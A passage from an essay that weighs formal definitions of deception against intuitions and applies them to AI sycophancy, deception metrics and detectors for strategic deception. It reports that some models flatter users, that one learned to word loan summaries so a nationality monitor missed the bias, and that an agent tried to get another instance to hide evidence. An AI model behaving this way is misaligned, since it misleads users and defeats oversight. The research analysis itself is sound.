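There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on correctness, which may have removed the motive to please before the comparison began. Second, a habit acquired in training would persist even with nobody watching. If we count training as part of the sender, the motive may lie there.

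### Evidence from inside the models

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends the third description. He studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in twelve models whose weights are public. He ranked the heads by how strongly they responded to the difference between true and false statements, then by how strongly they responded to whether a user's opinion was correct. The two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. When he silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it agreed with false opinions 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy in judging statements barely changed (69% and 70%). Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway.

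The experiment on Gemma supports a slightly different claim. Silencing the heads made the model give in where it had previously held out, so the signal that something was wrong had been preventing this in those cases. The rise to 81% tells us little about the cases we want to explain, the 28% in which the model agreed with its heads intact. Pandey has other evidence, including a Llama model whose rate of sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% after Meta retrained it, while the shared heads stayed largely the same. He uses "lying" to mean only that a signal inside the model separates true assertions from false ones, without implying that the model knows or intends anything.

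Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied only cases in which a model gave in. They used three models of modest size and questions that each model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. To find where the user's opinion took effect, they copied the model's internal state, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers, the opinion began to matter around layer 12, and the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. In runs with an opinion, the wrong answer's score rose at the point where the right answer's would otherwise have risen. So the opinion influenced how the model reached its answer, rather than making it replace a right answer it had already produced. This is closer to persuasion than to lying.

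The result was different when the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten heads that mattered most were the same as before, compared with eight of ten when the user stated the opinion in another form. Several of the new heads strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Here the model does seem to represent the correct answer internally while moving away from it.

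In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and between 15% and 34% when given a false counter-claim. Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions and found that their representations were more unified in one Google model and more distinct in a Meta model.

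So the same system may behave like all three chatbots: it may agree with anything about cats and dogs, be persuaded by a stated opinion about physics, and, when the user sounds doubtful, abandon an answer that it still represents. A single verdict on whether sycophancy is deception would ignore these differences. The definitions also call for different evidence. Pandey's heads are irrelevant to the causal-game definition, which refers only to behaviour, but they are the kind of evidence one would look for under Mahon's strict definition.

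The difference matters when developers try to reduce sycophancy. If a model agrees because it is persuaded, training it to agree less may make it stubborn. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them when they came from a user and 27% when they came from a more credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. So the model that looked less sycophantic was also much less willing to accept good corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both rates together. Buchan had a similar problem when he shifted his model's internal state towards disagreement. It stopped agreeing with both sides about cats and dogs, but its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%.

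### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

There is less dispute about where models learn to please people. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons in which people chose between two replies. Matching the user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about 6%, a small effect that training applies many times.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company said that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users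 in small trials had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy.

This closely resembles the inflated evaluations in Lang and colleagues' model, with the user as the evaluator. The benefit to the sender is hard to identify in most AI cases, but here it is documented, because approval was part of the reward. If benefits in training count, the signalling and functional definitions can treat the false agreements as deception regardless of what the model wanted. But much of what OpenAI described falls outside every definition that requires misleading information or a false belief, since encouraging a person's anger, for example, may do harm without telling him anything untrue.

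### The cost to the receiver

Some sycophantic replies do not harm the user. Skyrms's definition does not count these as deception because it requires harm to the receiver. For the same reason, it excludes white lies, which people tell to spare others embarrassment or distress.

Suppose that a man gives a poor speech at a wedding and asks his sister how it went. She says that it was lovely. The payoffs, invented for illustration, are:

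| | He knows that it was poor | He believes that it was lovely |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | 3 | 6 |
| Brother | 2 | 8 |

If he gives her word any weight, her answer moves his probabilities away from the truth. She gains by avoiding an awkward conversation, but he gains too, so she hasn't deceived him on Skyrms's definition. Under the traditional definition she has, because she intentionally gave him a false belief that she doesn't hold. Skyrms's verdict also depends on what happens later. If the brother volunteers to speak at the next wedding and the guests laugh at him, his payoff may fall below 2, and her answer would then count as deception.

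Fallis and Lewis give two arguments for dropping the clause. The first is that the clause rules out altruistic deception, even though we often deceive people for their own good, as with white lies. This argument relies on how we use the word "deception", so it might not persuade a biologist who cares only about conflicts between animals.

Their second argument, which they consider more important, concerns the purpose of the conditions. Requiring a benefit to the sender is meant to exclude accidents by explaining why the sender keeps sending a misleading signal. The receiver's loss doesn't help explain this, since the sister would have the same reason to say "lovely" whether her brother gained or lost by hearing it. Receivers' losses do affect how long a deception can last, because receivers who lose by a signal have a reason to stop heeding it. But that doesn't justify requiring a loss, since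 a short-lived deception is still a deception.

Skyrms wrote that one could argue over the clause requiring a cost to the receiver, and that he didn't think the choice mattered much. Researchers on animal signals are divided too. Marc Hauser includes the cost, while William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki leave it out. The choice matters little in the mating games, because the males who are misled also lose, but it matters a good deal with chatbots. A user who enjoys hearing that her poem is wonderful, and never tries to publish it, is better off than if she knew the truth. The flattery therefore isn't deception if the definition includes the clause, but if it doesn't, a chatbot that benefits from her approval has deceived her. The result also depends on whether the modeller gives her any stake in knowing how good her poems are.

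### Lies that cost the liar

Even if the signalling definition no longer requires harm to the receiver, it still requires a benefit to the sender, which excludes unselfish lies. Suppose a nurse falsely tells a dying patient that his estranged son has telephoned. The patient is comforted, while the nurse gains nothing and risks losing her job. Most people would say that she deceived him, however kindly, but under either version of the definition she didn't, because she got no benefit.

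Fallis and Lewis consider the objection that their condition excludes altruistic deception. They answer with the standard explanation of altruism in evolutionary biology, which is that it benefits the altruist's genes. Artiga and Paternotte had described hypothetical animals that harm themselves by misleading others but help their relatives survive. Fallis and Lewis, following Skyrms, count this as a benefit to the sender. The answer works for animals that protect their kin, but not for the nurse, who is unrelated to the patient.

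Fallis and Lewis concede in a note that people sometimes deceive intentionally without benefiting in any respect, and that sender-receiver games may be unable to represent this because they replace intentions with costs and benefits. They defend the benefit condition because people usually deceive others to gain by it, so the condition covers the vast majority of human cases. This is a fair defence of a useful rule, but they rejected Skyrms's own test of benefit partly because they thought a correct definition shouldn't have exceptions.

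One could instead widen benefit to include the sender getting whatever they want. The nurse wanted the patient to be comforted, and he was, so she benefited. But then anyone who misleads on purpose benefits whenever it works, and the benefit condition in effect becomes a condition on intention. That would defeat the aim of a theory meant to apply to bacteria.

The causal-game definition has no benefit condition, but it may still miss the nurse's deception, for a different reason. It infers the patient's beliefs from his decisions. If he writes a letter forgiving his son, which he wouldn't have done without the news, the test can show that he believes the news, and the nurse deceives him if she lied to get him to write it. If he only smiles and falls asleep, he has made no decision for her to cause, so the definition can't count her as deceiving him. Many white lies are like this because they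 are meant only to change how someone feels.

The signalling definition's benefit condition excludes the nurse's lie but can include the same lie from a chatbot. A model that tells a grieving user something comforting and false may get a good rating for it, and a model trained on such ratings has benefited in the sense the definition requires.

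## How disputes between a formula and an intuition are settled

Under the signalling definition, a signal is deceptive only if the sender benefits, so a nurse who comforts a dying man with an invented telephone call doesn't deceive him, because she gains nothing by it. Most people would say she does. Someone who wants to resolve the conflict could rewrite the benefit condition, or keep it and explain why people are wrong about the nurse. They could also say that "deception" covers two different things, one found in cases like the nurse's and the other in animal signals such as those of fireflies. Or they could set the nurse aside and ask which definition agrees best with people's judgements over many cases, or which is most useful.

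### Revising the formula

When a formal definition of deception conflicts with an intuition, philosophers usually revise the definition to fit the intuition. The essay *Defining Deception* proposes that a trait deceives if it breaks the link between a stimulus and the world that another organism has evolved to rely on, as an anglerfish's lure does when it wriggles like food. The essay explicitly recommends this definition because it should include every case we want to call deception and exclude the rest.

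The best argument for testing definitions against counterexamples is that a good counterexample shows which condition is at fault. Artiga and Paternotte think signalling games tend to suggest the wrong kind of definition, but they still value examples from those games as constraints on any definition.

Fallis and Lewis use counterexamples against two rivals to Skyrms's definition. One is Godfrey-Smith's idea that a use of a signal is deceptive if the receiver would stop responding as he does once that use became common. In the mating game with the leaning signals, this definition counts the false claim as honest and the true one as deceptive. Adding a requirement that the male go back to what he would have done without a signal doesn't help. When true claims become too common, he goes to the water, which is where he would have gone if he had heard nothing.

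The objection is strong for the true claim, which raises the male's probability for the female's real type from 1/3 to 7/9 and which nobody would call deceptive. It is weaker for the false claim, where it works only if the claim is deceptive. Fallis and Lewis call the false claim deceptive because it misleads the male and benefits the female, but that is their own definition of deception. Godfrey-Smith could reply that the claim only sends the male to the beach, where a vague but true signal would also have sent him.

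The other rival is McWhirter, who began with a list of characteristics that a definition should have and found that no earlier definition had them all. His own compares one sender's habits with those of senders in general. She misuses signal M in state S if both of these hold:

Pr(S | M from her) > Pr(S | M from the population)

Pr(S′ | M from the population) > Pr(S′ | M from her), for some false state S′

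If the sender also benefits, she deceives a receiver who knows only the general habit. This fits people who say "I love you" to their own advantage when most people say it only if they mean it.

The counterexample has three equally likely states. Given how senders generally use M, receiving it moves the receiver's probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. One sender uses M only in the first two states, so a receiver who knew her habits would move to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. When she sends M in the first state, she meets both of McWhirter's conditions for deception. But the receiver, who relies on the general habit, raises his probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/5, so she has left him better informed. She differs from other senders only in being more reliable than he realises. McWhirter could add that the signal must leave the receiver worse informed than before, but that would bring back the condition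 he had replaced.

The search for a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, shows where repeated revision can lead. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined it using the kind of causal model that the causal-game definition also uses. Roughly, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first, given some permitted change in the other circumstances. Mark Hopkins and Pearl then described an execution in which one guard loads a second guard's gun, the second guard doesn't fire, and a third guard shoots the prisoner with his own gun. On the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second guard had fired and the third had not.

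Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to exclude this. In 2015 Halpern simplified it so that the only permitted change was to hold some circumstances as they actually were. The simpler version also gives an odd verdict when lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a match there, and either would have started the fire. It counts the two together as a cause, but neither by itself.

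Some conflicts would remain after any revision of this kind. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this puts an antidote in it. Either would have been enough to save him, so the equations are the same as for the forest fire. But people who blame the match for the fire don't credit the antidote with the man's survival. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding information about what is normal, which the equations did not contain.

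The probabilities shift identically in the cases of the empty cup and the firefly's flash, but people judge the two cases differently. A better measure of accuracy could not separate them. Fallis and Lewis later added the content of the signal, which comes from outside the probabilities. A counterexample of this sort shows that the formula lacks an input, so adjusting how it uses its existing inputs can't resolve the problem.

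Revising a formula also makes it less exact. Fallis and Lewis concede that Skyrms's formula is easy to apply, but they compare relying on it to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. They have no agreed measure of accuracy to replace it, and no general rule for when a benefit makes a misleading signal more than an accident. They can identify clear examples of deception and leave the other cases undecided, but a computer program that has to approve or reject every policy can't leave any undecided.

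### Keeping the formula

Rudolf Carnap gave the best defence of a formula that conflicts with ordinary usage. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, though not necessarily closely, as well as exact, fruitful and as simple as those aims allow. His example was "fish". Zoologists replaced a word for animals that live in water with a narrower class of cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life, which excluded whales. Calling a whale a fish may have been correct in the old sense of the word, but zoologists could state many more general truths about the new class.

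Fallis and Lewis treated "deceptive" in a similar way when they called the predatory firefly sneaky but not deceptive. On their account, the verdict may feel wrong because her flash did mislead males when the mimicry began, and she still hides the truth from them.

The parallel with "fish" holds only if the narrower definition of "deception" helps us find general truths about signalling, as the narrower "fish" did for zoology. The only good candidate is that if a receiver knows a sender's habits, she cannot mislead him in every state. But that is a claim about misleading, and we can state it without the word "deception".

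A formula's defenders can also too easily find another word for an awkward case, calling the firefly sneaky, the nurse kind or the weak garrison prudent instead of deceptive. Unless someone has a separate account of sneakiness, the new word lets them keep the formula without explaining anything, and defenders of a worse formula could do the same.

Nelson Goodman held in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we amend a rule of inference if it leads to inferences we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the same idea to principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point of this adjustment reflective equilibrium. He gave weight only to considered judgements, which people make calmly and without a stake in the answer.

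Someone might accept the accuracy test, be certain that the empty cup doesn't mislead the player, and think that the firefly deceives the male. These three views are inconsistent if deception depends only on the accuracy of probabilities. Someone who is surer of the test than of the firefly will give up the judgement about the firefly. Someone who is equally sure of all three will give up the assumption about probabilities. Fallis and Lewis gave up the judgement in one paper and the assumption in a later one about the same insects. Adjusting definitions and intuitions to fit each other can make one person's views consistent, but it can't settle a disagreement between two people whose views are each consistent.

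### Splitting the concept

O'Connor (2020), in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, points out that people generally base judgements of what is deceptive on human behaviour, and suggests that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind them. Davis quotes this in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* and adds that he doesn't much care about tidy definitions of English words. He wants to understand how people and animals build shared signals and how others corrupt them, even if that means splitting some familiar concepts.

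Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish kinds of deception by adapting a scheme that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson had proposed for animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its body, and can't stop. An opossum that plays dead deceives by a conditioned response, and so does a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, which Smith and colleagues call complex or tactical deception. One could test which description fits the dog by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit, without considering what its owner thinks.

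The split has a practical purpose. Flattery from a chatbot can do harm, but developers can measure it and change the training. A system that deceived tactically might work out how they were measuring it and behave well only during the measurements. Smith and colleagues therefore want a detector for tactical deception in particular. The split also makes some disputes about moths less heated, since people who disagree about whether a moth is a deceiver may agree about everything moths do.

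But splitting the concept helps only if the parts are easier to recognise than the whole, and the dog case shows that they may not be. It also gives no single answer to people who need one. Judges applying the Theft Act had to decide whether a guess was deception, and Parliament settled the question by including reckless deception rather than by splitting the concept. Without some limit, every awkward case could also get its own category.

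### Measuring agreement with human judgement

The intuitions in these disputes mostly come from the people who wrote the papers. But Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected other people's intuitions in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*.

Pairs of language models hold four kinds of conversation. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide up some books, hats and balls. One model in each pair is the speaker, whose honesty is in question, and the other is a listener with no reason to be suspicious. In the house task, the speaker knows five facts, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. Another model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact.

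Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's distance from the truth, per message from the speaker:

R = (1/n) × (Σ |φ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub><sup>end</sup>| − Σ |φ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub><sup>start</sup>|)

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if it is false, b<sub>i</sub> is the listener's belief about it, and *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent. In one conversation from the paper, a donor starts wrong about two of the five facts and ends wrong about four, so the bracketed term equals 2.

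The paper also describes the metric in words, as the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth. By that description, a chatbot that agrees that antibiotics cure colds deceives Omar, who was already certain of it, more than it deceives Ines, who wasn't. But the formula subtracts the initial gap, so Ines scores 0.1 and Omar scores 0.

The formula has no term for what the speaker wants, believes or gains, so a seller who misremembers the garage scores the same as one who lies about it. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can overstate deception if the listener reads too much into small cues, and understate it if the listener is sceptical. They think this does not affect their own results because their simulated listener is rational.

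They compared the metric with four others. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, from 1 (least deceptive) to 5. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
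| Deception count | Share of messages that a judging model says are meant to deceive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judging model says are deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | The judging model's average score for how deceptive each message is | 0.584 |

The two metrics that track the listener's beliefs did better than the three that ask a model to judge the speaker. This could be evidence that people judge deception by its effects, or it could mean that the judging model is bad at recognising intentions.

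A metric can correlate highly and still give a verdict nobody would accept. Deceptive regret, the runner-up, counts any change of belief, so a speaker who corrects a listener's mistakes gets a high score for deception. Yet its correlation is within 0.05 of the best metric's. With 60 conversations, the usual 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

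A definition can therefore match people's judgments about ordinary conversations well and still give absurd verdicts on a type of case that rarely comes up in them. The formal definitions disagree about cases of that type, such as mimics at equilibrium and garrisons that always defend, which don't resemble house sellers. Researchers could ask a large group of people about these cases. That would at least show whether philosophers' intuitions are widely shared, but not what to do if the group split evenly.

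The metric also measures only the degree of misalignment, so someone has to decide how much counts as deception. The paper's headline claim that models deceive in about 26% of their turns matches the average of the deception count over the four tasks (0.263), not belief misalignment.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the house seller, penalising it for belief misalignment over the whole conversation. These are some of the results:

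| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama model, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger Llama model, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma model, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning (KTO) for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

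Training against misalignment reduced it by 77.6%. The seller's average reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, though rewards varied widely and Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider the drop significant. Honesty may not have caused it, because a model trained for reward alone also got 0.40. Supervised training on filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the scores run from 0 to 1 and their meaning depends on how the researchers rescaled them. If 0 is the greatest possible improvement in the listener's beliefs and 1 is the greatest possible damage, then 0.5 means no change. The reported average of 0.41 for eight models under ordinary instructions would then mean that listeners ended up slightly better informed, and a percentage reduction would have no clear meaning. The researchers also measured the improvement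 with the metric they had used in training. The trained seller may have learned how the judging model estimates a buyer's beliefs without learning to inform buyers, and new human ratings of the seller would help to check this.

### Judging the definition by its use

One could say that a formal definition is a tool, so what matters is what one can predict, prove or prevent with it, not whether it matches anybody's intuitions. Sahbane and colleagues offer the most direct test so far in their two small games.

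The shielding method checks policies against the causal-game definition and blocks any it classes as deceptive. The other method only cuts the link between the sender's decision and the target's. Both methods kept the sender honest in the war game.

In the second game, S reports a number (0, 1 or 2) and T bets on it. Only the shielded S learned anything, because S could earn only through T's bets. One time in ten, S would earn more if T bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Even if S misreports in those cases, T does best to follow the reports.

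The advantage of shielding comes entirely from the second game, where the verdict is little disputed. When S misreports, T acts on a false belief that S doesn't share, and S gains while T loses. If T knows how often S misreports, T's probability for the true number falls from 1/3 to 1/10. The traditional, causal-game and signalling definitions all count this as deception, so a shield built on any of them would have blocked it.

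In the war game, by contrast, whether S learned to be honest did depend on a disputed verdict. The signalling definition does not count the bluff as deception, because T's probabilities don't change. A shield based on that definition would therefore have let S bluff and earn 2.9 on average instead of 2.8.

The usefulness of the result does not settle the dispute either. When the shield stops the bluff, S loses 0.1 per game and T gains 0.1, because T can now attack exactly when S is weak. This gives anyone who wants to protect T a reason to use the shield, whether or not we call the bluff deception, but it gives no reason to someone who only wants T's probabilities to match the facts, because they already did without the shield.

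The experiments also can't distinguish a good definition from a crude one, because a checker that rejected every departure from honesty would have produced the same policies in both games. Testing the definition would require a game in which some profitable policy differs from the honest one but isn't deceptive, to see whether the shield allows it.

Proofs are no better as evidence for a definition. Universal deception is possible in equilibrium on McWhirter's definition but not on the accuracy test, and both results can be correct. It makes sense to prefer a definition for the theorem it allows one to prove only if there is a separate reason to want that theorem rather than the opposite one.

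### Cases that nobody can label

All five approaches work best when the right verdict on some cases is beyond doubt. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack such cases for AI systems. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they found three obstacles to labelling any example of it with confidence.

In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for another instance of itself that decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think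 the habit is more likely but say that more investigation is needed to tell.

A model that gives a false answer may be playing a part. A widely used test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist would. When asked to guess the job of someone who would write prompts like those in the test, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

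Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had trouble persuading it otherwise. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was sincere when it said so. But after the scenarios from the honesty test, a single message telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always made it call itself Gemini again.

They trace these difficulties to what it means to have a belief. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having one. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In a conversation, the model also does nothing except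 talk, so no other behaviour could contradict what it says.

This weakens each way of settling a dispute:

- A counterexample refutes a formula only if its own verdict is certain. A definition that excludes the President's bodyguard can't be refuted by him, because nobody knows whether he deceives anyone.
- Explaining an intuition away is unnecessary if people have no firm intuition about the case.
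- Splitting off tactical deception requires telling tactics from habits, which is the hard part.
- Human raters see only the transcript. If all of them called Gemini's answer to the President deceptive, this would tell us how it looked.
- A detector for strategic deception needs genuine examples to test it on, or its apparent success may come from recognising something else.

The argument applies mainly to definitions that refer to the speaker's beliefs or intentions. We can find out whether a listener's beliefs moved away from the truth, or whether an evaluator overestimated a policy, without settling what the speaker believed or intended. In a toy game, the modeller stipulates all the facts, so every verdict is a calculation. But these verdicts are certain only because the definitions behind them leave out what people disagree about. Certainty about a listener's beliefs doesn't answer the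 objection that someone can be misled without being deceived.

Among several ways round the problem, Smith and colleagues consider trusting a model's written reasoning when it states an intention to deceive. They think this gives sound labels for current models, but it would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its plan, and more capable models may learn to leave such plans out. They are more hopeful about agents that act in realistic settings, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. METR reports behaviour of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to get another instance to hide evidence. That behaviour is easier to label than anything the model might have said while playing a role.

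### Surprise, and what to check

Defenders of a formula may welcome a counterintuitive verdict as a sign that we have learned something. They argue that a definition would have no content of its own if it only repeated what we already thought.

But bad definitions also give surprising verdicts. The bare dictionary definition makes a white object in red light a deceiver. Under Skyrms's test, a detective can be misled by a clue and misled again by forgetting it. A rule that a message is deceptive if it has an even number of words would surprise us about half the time. Surprise shows only that a definition has consequences beyond the cases its author had in mind. People were also surprised to learn that whales are not fish, and zoologists justified that verdict by everything else they could then say about fish. So a surprising verdict needs other support, and there are a few places to look for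 it.

One consideration is whether the verdict stays the same under arbitrary changes to the model. The verdict on the war game does not. It depends on comparing S's policy of always defending with the honest policy. Suppose the designer instead started the shield from a policy of always retreating, which might seem cautious because it never leads T to mistake a weak S for a strong one. If T were sure to hold off, S would earn 2.9 by always defending and 2.1 by always retreating, so S would still prefer to defend. By the causal-game test, S therefore did not defend in order to make T hold off, and the checker would find no deception and let S bluff.

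A reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example that exposes the same weakness in the logarithmic measure of accuracy. Suppose that 49 of every hundred people are good and 51 are evil, and that everyone tells the truth except two of the evil ones. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes, but he is one of the evil liars. If the only states are good and evil, then by the logarithmic measure he has misled you, because your probability that he is evil has fallen from 51% to 4%. But if evil liars count as a separate state, he has informed you, because your probability for the true state has risen from 2% to 4%. By the Brier rule he has misled you either way, which counts in favour of that rule independently of the firefly example.

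Sobel's definition has trouble with what looks like a plain lie in the betting game. The lie is deceptive if T trusts every report completely, but not if T allows for one false report in ten, because the truthful report would then have left T with a small probability for the third number, and the lie rules that number out. There is a fact about what T expects, so the modeller's choice here isn't arbitrary. But it is hard to see why such a minor fact should decide whether a plain lie deceives.

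It also helps to ask whether the condition behind the verdict has an independent justification, and whether that justification applies to the case. The signalling definition excludes the nurse because she doesn't benefit. The benefit condition is justified as a way to rule out signals that mislead by accident, but the nurse misled her patient on purpose, so her exclusion is a side effect.

Skyrms's version of the benefit condition can also be met where its justification does not hold. Fallis and Lewis describe a strategy for the game with two types of female in which amphibious females claim to be terrestrial half the time, and terrestrial females claim to be amphibious a fifth of the time. By Skyrms's measure, the amphibious females benefit from their false claim. But the strategy's average payoff is 5.8, lower than the 6 they would get by always revealing their type. The supposed benefit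 therefore does not explain why females would keep to this strategy when they could be honest.

The most demanding test of a verdict is whether it predicts anything that a rival verdict doesn't. Someone who calls the weak garrison a deceiver, using the causal-game definition with honesty as the reference, predicts that the garrison would retreat if it were safe from attack. An opponent using the signalling definition predicts that T learns nothing from seeing S defend. Both predictions are true and each side can accept both, so no observation of the game could decide between the verdicts.

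Godfrey-Smith's definition does better as a tool for prediction than as an account of ordinary usage. It correctly predicts that the male in the mating game will respond differently if amphibious females tell the truth too often. That prediction might be useful to a biologist, even though "deceptive" is the wrong word for what the females are doing. Rejecting the definition because of the word would mean losing the prediction, unless the definition were kept under another name.

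If deception requires the policy to exist because it looks good, then calling the agent that skips NumPy deceptive also implies that training with a more suspicious evaluator would change its behavior, as it did in Lang and colleagues' experiments. We should expect the script with the missing line to stay the same.
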